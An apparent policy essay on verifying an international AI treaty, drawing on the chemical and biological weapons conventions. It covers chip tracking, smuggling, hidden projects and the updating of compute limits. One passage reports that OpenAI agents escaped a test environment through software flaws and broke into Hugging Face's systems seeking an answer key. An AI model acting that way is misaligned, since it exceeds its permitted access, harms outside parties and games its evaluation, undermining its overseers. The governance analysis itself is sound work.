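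Banning the research would by itself discourage much of it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That is plausible for companies, which need investors and could not openly advertise illegal jobs. The estimate is of little use for a government project whose staff have no reason to fear their own police. AI models are also doing more of the research, so a secret project may soon need very few people, though it would still need chips.

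### Whistleblowers and resident assessors

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher proposes modelling one on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. Someone who exposes a secret government project would also need asylum for themselves and their family. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates such programmes as simple and ready to use, but considers their effect uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, ran for 15 years before a senior insider defected.

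Resident assessors can look for problems without waiting for someone to come forward. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and in 2026 AI companies began voluntarily admitting outside assessors. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and published its original review, an updated version and a list of the differences (METR, 2026).

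In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains that the four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

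These arrangements resemble the trial inspections that chemical companies hosted before the CWC. Both sides are learning what an outsider needs to see and what can stay secret, and AI companies will find it harder to argue that outsiders cannot work in their laboratories. But the assessors are poorly suited to verifying a treaty, because the companies chose them and can end their access. The Chinese government is unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company. The assessors also study how models behave and how companies manage risk, and none of them is responsible for proving to a foreign government that no undeclared training run took place.

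### Reporting laws as a start on national declarations

Several governments have begun to require AI companies to report to them, which is the domestic half of a declaration system like the Chemical Weapons Convention's. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety rules and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

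The European Union requires developers of models it considers a systemic risk to report serious incidents. Such models include those above the AI Act's compute threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models...*, August 2026). China requires models to be registered and tested as part of what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the world's most extensive AI regulation.

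The chemical industry's reports are much more useful to an inspector than incident reports, because they arrive every year and contain quantities that officials can check. A company files an incident report only after it notices that something has gone wrong. Where governments ask AI developers about computation, they rely on the developers' own figures, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking those figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

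An executive order of October 2023 brought the United States closer to a real declaration by requiring developers to report their largest training runs. It also covered computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. The order showed that a government can collect such figures, but nobody tested whether they were complete. The United States revoked the order in January 2025.

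## Whether a secret AI programme would be found in time

Inspectors can count only the chips that a government shows them. The Soviet Union hid the purpose of Biopreparat for 15 years, and a government that wanted a banned AI system could try to hide its programme in a similar way. It might need to keep the secret for much less time, though, and finding the system after it is finished might be of little use.

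### From fermenters to data centres

Most parts of the Soviet programme have a rough counterpart in AI.

| Soviet programme | AI counterpart | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes that officially made vaccines and pesticides | A commercial or academic AI laboratory | Lawful and banned models come from much the same work, so the cover story may be nearly true |
| Fermenters | Data centres | Advanced chips come from a few factories, and satellites can see large sites |
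| The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk | An AI agent that escapes from a test, or a stolen model | The victims may be abroad, where foreign investigators can examine the evidence |
| Vladimir Pasechnik, the director who defected | A whistleblower | Far fewer people need to know, but one of them could bring out files |
| Tonnes of stored anthrax | A file of model weights | The finished system may give its owner a decisive advantage at once |

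The cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak stayed uncertain for years because foreigners could not investigate at the site. An AI accident might leave evidence outside the country that caused it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment through previously unknown software flaws and broke into another company's computers, those of Hugging Face, looking for an answer key. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses the case in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A similar break-in could expose a secret state project. But a break-in seldom points to its source as clearly as the line of anthrax deaths pointed to the Soviet army's laboratory, and a careful or lucky project might never have an accident.

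Whistleblowers may be a weaker safeguard than the Soviet case suggests. At Biopreparat's rate of one senior defector in more than 200,000 person-years, a project with 500 people would have about a 0.5% chance of producing a defector in two years. The real chance is probably much higher, because AI researchers often have friends at foreign companies and would understand what they were building. Soviet scientists could seldom travel, and many did not know what their work was for. Even so, designing a treaty to rely on someone coming forward from a small project would be a big risk.

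### The traces of a large project

A project that trained a frontier model from scratch would have to buy chips in bulk and build or take over a large data centre. Outsiders can already use satellite images to check what companies say about such sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee, with commercial announcements and found inconsistencies. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power use by counting its cooling units and fans.

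Image-recognition software works well for finding large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which the software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to examine one by one, while tens of thousands are smaller. However, the test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than published research.

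Hiring also leaves traces. If a project recruited a hundred well-known researchers, their colleagues would notice that they had left and stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals no longer carried work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. A halt in publication is a weaker clue in AI, because leading companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

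Harack and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside can show the broad outline of another country's activity, such as its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably show what the computers are doing. Satellite photographs of Soviet germ plants had the same limitation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation, which suggests that much of this capability still has to be developed.

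### What chip smuggling says about tracking

Chip tracking has already had one large test. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

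Prosecutors and journalists have publicly alleged that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s were diverted to China, and two cases account for most of that total. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China.

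Much less shows up in public records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched about six months of Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 suspicious shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth another $13.4 million. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and the Super Micro case alone involves more than a hundred times as much money.

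Epoch AI estimated the total from the known cases by assuming that authorities and reporters had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this detection rate partly on those for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is an informed guess. A separate estimate, which multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, gave a similar total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

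These cases suggest that tracking every chip would be difficult. One order, worth 120 million dollars, was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI lists its 2,400 chips among those diverted. Investigators also tend to learn of a diversion after the chips have gone, which helps them trace a smuggler's earlier sales but is not timely detection.

However, only one of the two governments was trying to enforce the rules. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, and dozens of dealers advertised them openly. Under a treaty, China would have to prosecute those dealers and declare the chips their customers had bought. Most buyers would have little reason to resist, since they wanted the chips for ordinary work. The smuggling record is therefore better evidence about export controls than about a treaty that both governments support. It is also weak evidence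 about a government that joins a treaty intending to cheat, which could be much more careful than a dealer looking for customers.

### How many chips could stay hidden

The most detailed estimates come from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Its *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China slow AI development together and put off superintelligence until 2040. Both governments would find almost all existing chips and move them to sites that the other side can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, gives the share found as 98.5% in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in giant data centres that would be hard to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others.

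A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments do their part competently. The median is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The group behind the estimate says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

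Public data leave a larger gap. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. With more work, the number without a known owner might fall to around a million, or 5%. Governments with access to company records should do better, but accounting for 98.5% looks optimistic when smuggled chips alone may have reached 3% of the world's computing power.

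Whether the missing 1.5% of chips is dangerous depends on what the treaty does with the rest. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Under Plan A, monitored companies keep adding chips and improving their models, so a hidden project with a fixed supply falls further behind. A strict ban would stop everyone else from advancing. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 1.5 million H100s could in theory reach it in about 11 minutes. The hidden project would then only have to overtake models that were no longer improving, so a strict ban requires finding more of the chips than Plan A does.

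### Fifteen years or two

Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance each year of discovering a secret programme. The chance that they discover it within n years is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

A programme that lasts 15 years, as Biopreparat did before Pasechnik defected, has a 96% chance of discovery, compared with 36% for one that lasts two years. The table also assumes that other governments need six months to respond. The last column gives the yearly chance of discovery needed for a 50% chance of finding the programme in time, which is the level that deters a state with as much to gain as to lose.

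| Length of programme | Found before it finishes | Found at least six months before | Yearly chance needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 96% | 96% | 5% |
| 5 years | 67% | 63% | 14% |
| 2 years | 36% | 28% | 37% |
| 1 year | 20% | 11% | 75% |

An intelligence service that would almost certainly catch a second Biopreparat would therefore miss most two-year programmes. The 20% annual figure may also be too high. One senior defector in about 15 years suggests a rate closer to 7% a year, which would give a two-year programme only a 14% chance of discovery. The chance of discovery would also vary from year to year. A project is probably easiest to notice while it is buying chips and building facilities, which helps the treaty because those stages come first.

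A cheat can gain more from finishing quickly than from hiding well. A two-year programme with a 10% yearly risk of discovery has a 19% chance of being found before it finishes, almost the same as the 20% chance for a one-year programme with a 20% yearly risk. But if others need six months to respond, the chance of finding the programme in time is 15% for the slower one and 11% for the faster one. The main limit on speed is that a faster programme needs more chips at once, which makes it easier to detect.

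Estimates of how long an AI programme would take range from months to over a decade. In Gan's example, the trailing country catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 if it has as much computing power as the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would take over ten years. If the risk of discovery is 20% a year, outsiders have an 8% chance of finding the programme within 4.4 months and an 89% chance within ten years. The estimates differ mainly because Gan's country cheats with all its computing power, whereas the hidden project has only the chips it managed to divert.

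A member of the AI Futures Project writes in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* that secret projects become much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI can automate the programming behind AI research. Most of a cheating party's researchers would then be AI systems from the start.

### Three kinds of violator

A state with an undeclared site controls its own police and courts, so staff cannot safely report the site to anyone in the country. The state's weakness is that it has to obtain chips without anyone noticing they are missing. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with monitored projects. This kind of violator most resembles Biopreparat, and accurate chip records would do the most to stop it.

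A state that misuses a declared site already has the chips, power and engineers, and could finish in months, so monitoring would have to be continuous, though not perfect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", an opponent who cheats only if it expects to escape notice. A moderate chance of detection can deter such an opponent, so inspectors do not have to make every secret computation physically impossible. The argument fails if a government no longer cares about being noticed, because it could expel the inspectors and start training openly. Others would know the same day, and would then have perhaps 4 to 12 months to respond, if Gan's example is roughly right.

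A company acting without its government is the easiest of the three to catch, if its government is looking. Officials can search its offices, demand its electricity bills and protect employees who report it. If it rents computing power, the supplier may notice the programme. Seferis and Fist (2026) found in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect customers who arrange their work to avoid reporting rules.

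The leading AI companies, however, have very large computing resources of their own and might need little time to complete a secret programme. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it at least plausible that a company would want to automate its research in secret if this could produce extremely powerful systems within a few months. It also gives reasons to doubt that the secret would last. Training such systems might require contact with customers, foreign spies would probably find out, and employees become more likely to talk as the stakes rise. But a government that learned of the project might decide to protect it, and the company would then be as hard to police as a state.

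### Will chips remain easier to police than germs?

Optimists such as Scher and colleagues base their case on AI chips, which are expensive and specialised and have no equivalent in biology. Harack and colleagues add that chips, as physical objects, are easier to control than data or algorithms, and they expect AI to keep needing chips even if its methods change.

Pessimists reply that the number of chips needed keeps falling. *How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, and expects the last to fail first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that the amount of computation chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, work that now needs a 100-megawatt site would need less than 10 megawatts in five years, around the size at which satellite detection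 becomes doubtful. If better algorithms also halved the computation required each year, the same drop would take two years. Astral Codex Ten concedes that agreements of this kind become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether a treaty could slow this trend. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that limits on giant data centres would fail as long as researchers could publish freely, because somebody would probably find an algorithm that made modest hardware dangerous. Another commenter estimated, without giving a calculation, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would make such a discovery less likely. A member of the project replied to the critic that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder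 for the public to judge the risks.

Chips currently make AI easier to police than biology, but this advantage will probably last for years rather than decades unless governments also restrain research. Because the advantage shrinks with time, governments have good reason to start registering new chips before they agree on what to ban. If they tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for older chips, which wear out and fall behind newer models.

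## Keeping a ban's definitions up to date

A treaty that limits training computation would have to keep updating its limits, because developers keep learning to do more with the same chips. Members of the CWC face a slower version of this problem, because chemists keep finding new poisons and the CWC's schedules determine which ones members must declare.

### Advisers without a vote

The CWC gives the OPCW's director-general a Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members the director-general appoints after consulting governments, which may suggest names. Members serve up to two consecutive three-year terms and speak for themselves rather than for their countries. They can warn that a new substance deserves attention or that inspectors need better instruments, but only member states can propose or adopt changes to the schedules.

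Members can change the treaty's schedules without ratification by nearly 200 governments. The director-general evaluates a proposed change, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If the Council supports the change, it binds all members unless one objects within another 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to the annual conference, which can decide by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces its approval.

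### How Novichok reached Schedule 1

Members first used this shortcut to add chemicals to the schedules in 2019, for the Novichok nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, the chemist who exposed the programme, published chemical structures in a 2008 book. The US State Department told its diplomats in 2009 to avoid discussing the book, according to a cable that WikiLeaks released. The advisory board mentioned Novichok in its report for the 2013 review conference, but wrote that it had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. Governments that knew more had a reason to stay quiet, since anyone can learn from a new schedule entry which molecules to try.

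| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Novichok attack in Salisbury |
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of agents |
| November 2018 | Russia makes a rival proposal that covers more chemicals |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council supports the three countries' proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts that proposal and a revised version of Russia's |
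| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

The procedure took almost 20 months, and this was a fairly easy case, because Russia and its accusers each wanted to list something.

The new list proved incomplete within weeks. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent, which OPCW laboratories found was not on any schedule. Both attacks were still illegal because the general purpose criterion already covered both agents. The 2019 change added duties to declare the chemicals and rights to inspect them, so the slow procedure weakened the checks on Novichok but not the ban itself.

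### The OPCW's working group on AI

The advisory board included a section on AI in its 2018 report on new science and later recommended a working group on AI, according to the OPCW (2025). The director-general announced the group in July 2024. Its 15 members came from the board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. They worked through 2025 and published their findings in March 2026 in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

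They found that AI is already speeding up the way chemists plan syntheses and predict toxicity. The same tools could help someone design or modify a poison with less time and training, or find a route to a known nerve agent through ingredients that no schedule covers. The group wants OPCW staff to search for such routes first, by mapping the molecules around known agents and predicting how toxic, stable and detectable they would be.

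The group also worries that automated laboratories could make weapons projects harder to detect. Some run experiments by remote control and need fewer experienced chemists, so a project might no longer leave the traces that investigators expect. The group suggests drawing up new warning signs, such as strange queries on synthesis-planning websites or anonymous access to them. It also wants software that digitises members' declarations and flags inconsistencies, with experts checking the output.

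The OPCW experts' work took about 20 months from announcement to report, as long as the Novichok change. They concluded that one assessment with a fixed end date could not keep up with AI and asked for continuous monitoring, but by then their own mandate had expired. Their 16 recommendations are only advice, and none would change a schedule or bind an AI developer.

### A science mechanism for the BWC

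The BWC's definition doesn't rely on lists, so it stays up to date as new agents appear. In August 2026, according to CBW Events, the chairman of the treaty's working group mentioned reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. A government that kept such a virus as a weapon would break the treaty, even if no laboratory had seen it before.

Members have no one whose job is to tell them about such developments and judge which ones matter. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out this gap on 7 December. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, had already tried out an advisory body in February 2024. It brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to assess AI, and they too asked for a continuous review.

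The 2022 review conference proposed a permanent mechanism and left the details to the working group. The current plan has a Review Group, which would discuss chosen topics, and a smaller Reporting Committee of experts. According to CBW Events, delegations agreed in February 2026 that members' regular dues would pay for the committee's experts. In August they settled the wording on the committee's composition and on temporary working groups. They also made progress on a dispute over whether the experts should report every year or only to the review conferences held every five years, according to NTI.

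By the end of August, delegations had not agreed whether the new bodies would need consensus to act, or what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. Members were still negotiating the whole package when their last session opened on 7 December, so the BWC has no science body yet. The chairman hopes that the 2027 review conference can put some decisions into effect immediately, because they might otherwise have to wait until 2032.

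### How a compute threshold ages

Waiting until 2032 would be much worse for a limit on AI training. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every h months. After t months, a developer who stays within a fixed limit can build a model that would originally have required

2^(t/h) × the limit

| Computation needed halves every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Limit is ten times too loose after |
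|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 181 times | 27 months |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 1,024 times | 20 months |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times | about 1 million times | 10 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of the current rate. Epoch AI's estimate is 8 months, and the other two correspond to about 6 and 7½ months. The three-month row is a hypothetical faster rate, which could become realistic if AI systems take over much of the research. If a revision took as long as the Novichok change, the limit would be about 6 times too loose by the time it was revised at the eight-month rate, or about 100 times too loose at the three-month rate.

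Nobody knows precisely how fast the computation needed to train a model of a given capability is falling. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, which means the computation needed halved roughly every 13 months. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

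Small experiments can mislead because many innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. Negotiators therefore can't assume that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would become outdated at the same rate as one of 10²⁴.

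Patel and Han found that better data made the larger difference. Inspectors who count chips would not detect the use of better data, and a ban on research into new algorithms would not cover it.

### Seven years' progress in one

In November 2026 OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

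At the newer rate, one year brings as much improvement as seven years did before. A treaty conference that reset its limits every two years would now have to meet about every three and a half months to keep the amount of progress between meetings the same.

However, the figure does not show how quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated, because loss also falls when developers train with more computation, which a threshold would catch. The fast rate may not last either. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had much the same loss. He also reported a concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but he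 doubted this.

The catch-up explanation is plausible, and it would make the sevenfold figure a poor forecast. But if progress can stall for two years and then leap within months, a treaty's fixed review schedule will miss the leap. Members would need the right to call an early review when some measurement jumps.

OpenAI's loss figures also left out much of the progress during the quiet years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train further after pretraining.

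### Limiting the result instead of the computation

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the data to promote loss as a shared measure for safety rules. Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on loss would not become looser if a better method let developers reach the same loss with half the chips.

Under the plan described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

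The largest problem with a limit on loss is that loss measures only pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into that stage, which has its own safety problems.

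The scores are also hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz points out, companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Treaty members would need a common test text that no developer had trained on, and inspectors would need access to models at a stage that companies normally keep private.

A treaty could define the banned ability directly and test for it, but tests also go out of date. Once every new model passes a test, it can't show which models are more dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

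### Ways to revise a limit

Negotiators could write the revisions into the treaty, so that the compute limit halves every eight months without a vote. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 1.25 × 10²³ after two years. If the compute needed for a given capability actually halved every three months, the limit would still be 32 times too high by then.

Even if automatic adjustment kept the definition accurate, the limit would eventually fall too low for inspectors to check. Under the assumptions used earlier for hidden training runs, a month-long run at the original limit takes about 390 H100 chips. A run at the lowered limit would take 49 after two years and only 16 after about three, which is the size of cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared. Inspectors would then have to find clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard. Automatic adjustment would therefore only work for a time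 unless governments also slowed the research.

An AI treaty could instead copy the CWC, with a broad prohibition in the main text and the numbers and tests in an annex. If the annex were updated late, the checks would be weaker but the ban would still apply, as happened with Novichok. This would work less well for AI. Few governments doubted that the Salisbury poison was a weapon once investigators had identified it, but they could argue for years about whether a model that writes software meets a general description of a forbidden system.

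Members could also give a standing body the power to amend the annex. One precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The new limits bind even the members that voted against them, and no country has to ratify them. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission change the compute threshold, though the European Parliament and member governments can object.

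Neither case involved a technology that members regarded as decisive in war. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI. A body that needed both governments' consent might still work faster than a full conference, because a few specialists could meet every month.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN already has a body that might advise on such limits. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The experts serve in a personal capacity, much like those on the OPCW's board.

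The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), assesses opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel's mandate is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy, and it does not cover military AI. Governments would have to rewrite that mandate before the panel could set a limit in an arms treaty, and the American vote suggests they would struggle to agree on the change.

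Within its present rules, the panel could still publish a yearly estimate of how quickly the computation needed for a given ability is falling. Negotiators from rival countries could cite it without relying on one another's companies. The estimate would be only as good as the data, and developers hold the best figures. OpenAI, for example, kept its loss measurements private until two weeks before Kaplan replied with Anthropic's.

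### Who could bend or block the process

Most people who understand frontier training well enough to set a limit work, or used to work, for the companies it would bind. OpenAI proposed loss as a measure and supplied the first figures, which it calculated using its own code as test data. A treaty body would need test data from someone else, though OpenAI's role does not make the proposal wrong. The OPCW spread influence over its AI group more widely. The European Union and the United States paid for the work, China hosted a meeting, and the group's members came from 14 countries.

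Rules on conflicts of interest help only if breaking them has consequences. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events, who has served on advisory committees, answered the BWC delegates' worry about penalties by noting that a false declaration can damage an expert's reputation and future funding. That risk probably deters academic biologists, but it is a weaker deterrent for an AI researcher whose shares in a company may be worth more than a career of advisory posts.

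Leaks are harder to prevent than bias. To justify lowering the limit, advisers have to learn which new methods save computation, and anyone trying to evade the ban would want the same list. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that competitors can tell where OpenAI stands even from its loss figures. Advisers could publish only the new limit and keep their evidence secret, but governments that can't see the evidence may suspect that the limit was chosen to hurt them. Two or three experts cleared by each major power could review the evidence in private, but this would be slower, and smaller members would have to take the result on trust.

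The danger of deadlock depends mostly on what happens when members fail to agree. Under the BWC's consensus rule, one objection preserves the existing text. A fixed AI limit under that rule would grow looser every month, so a government that wanted a weaker ban would only have to keep objecting. Negotiators could reverse this default, as the CWC does for challenge inspections, by making the limit fall on schedule unless a large majority votes to hold it. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to win votes or threaten to leave the treaty. If the United States or China made that threat, the others would probably give way.

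## Accusations, attribution and propaganda

A government that wants an excuse to leave a treaty can accuse a rival of breaking it, but the accusation may still be true. Before other members punish anyone, they need *attribution*, a finding on who was responsible. Since 2019, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has had investigators who do this for attacks in Syria. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), members can consult the accused state or complain to the UN Security Council.

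### How the OPCW gained the power to name attackers

In 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks in Syria, the OPCW's director-general set up a Fact-Finding Mission. It could establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW body to identify those responsible. That body blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and Islamic State for others. Its work ended when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017.

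CWC members then bypassed the veto. At a special conference in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed only a two-thirds majority of the states voting. Russia argued that the decision gave the OPCW powers the treaty does not grant.

The new Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later. By then the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons in 39 incidents, and the joint body had attributed six of them. The team picked nine of the other 33, mainly by the number of casualties and the quality of the existing evidence. It began with three attacks on Ltamenah, a rebel-held town, in March 2017. The OPCW (2020) published the findings three years after the attacks.

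### From a crater to an air force brigade

At about six in the morning on 30 March 2017, people in Ltamenah heard an aircraft and then several impacts. One was quieter than the others and left no visible smoke. At least 60 people fell ill. Some shook and lost consciousness, and health workers saw pinpoint pupils, a typical sign of nerve agent poisoning.

The team never saw the crater, because Syria refused to cooperate. It relied on samples and fragments that other people had collected, so it had to rule out tampering. Investigators interviewed people who had been at the site, and a forensic institute authenticated video from the day of the attack. Two bomb fragments had no corrosion in that video but were corroded in images from July, which is consistent with the fragments being new to the site in March.

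Syria's government suggested that rebels staged such attacks, and the team tested this explanation. The small crater could not rule it out, since someone with the right amount of explosive could have made it on the ground. Other evidence was much harder to fake. Spotters who tracked aircraft to warn residents reported that an Su-22 jet had left Shayrat airbase, and other sources put its flight between 5:36 and 6:03. Only the Syrian air force flew that type in the area. Several fragments probably came from an M4000, a Syrian chemical bomb, and a fuze from the site had worked normally on impact. Two filling plugs were still intact, so it was extremely unlikely that anybody had added chemicals later. Laboratories found traces inside the plugs that matched Syria's method of making sarin.

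Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* also describes a key chemical that linked the Ltamenah sarin to the government's. The OPCW could compare the samples because Syria had declared a sarin programme and given up its ingredients for destruction. Even an incomplete declaration therefore helped investigators identify a weapon Syria had kept.

The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that an Su-22 of the air force's 50th Brigade had dropped the bomb. International inquiries commonly use this standard, which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The team thought that such an attack required orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish the chain of command. It left the member states to decide whether Syria had broken the treaty.

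Those states demanded that Syria declare the weapons involved. When it did not, they suspended its voting rights in April 2021, which they had never done to any member before (Newsday, 2026). The penalty came four years after the attack and had very little effect on a government under Russia's protection. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the Executive Council restored the rights by consensus in July 2026. Individuals may now face trial. By May 2026 the new authorities had detained 18 suspects over the old weapons programme, including former major generals (al-bab, *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts*, 2026).

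President Assad's fall also gave a rare chance to check the investigators' work. The undeclared bombs that inspectors found in 2026 included the type used at Ltamenah, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Searchers also found hexamine, a stabiliser that earlier investigations had identified in the government's sarin, as the advocacy group SNHR points out. Hexamine also has ordinary uses, and a matching bomb does not prove who dropped another one nine years earlier. But the finds make the staging theory even less plausible.

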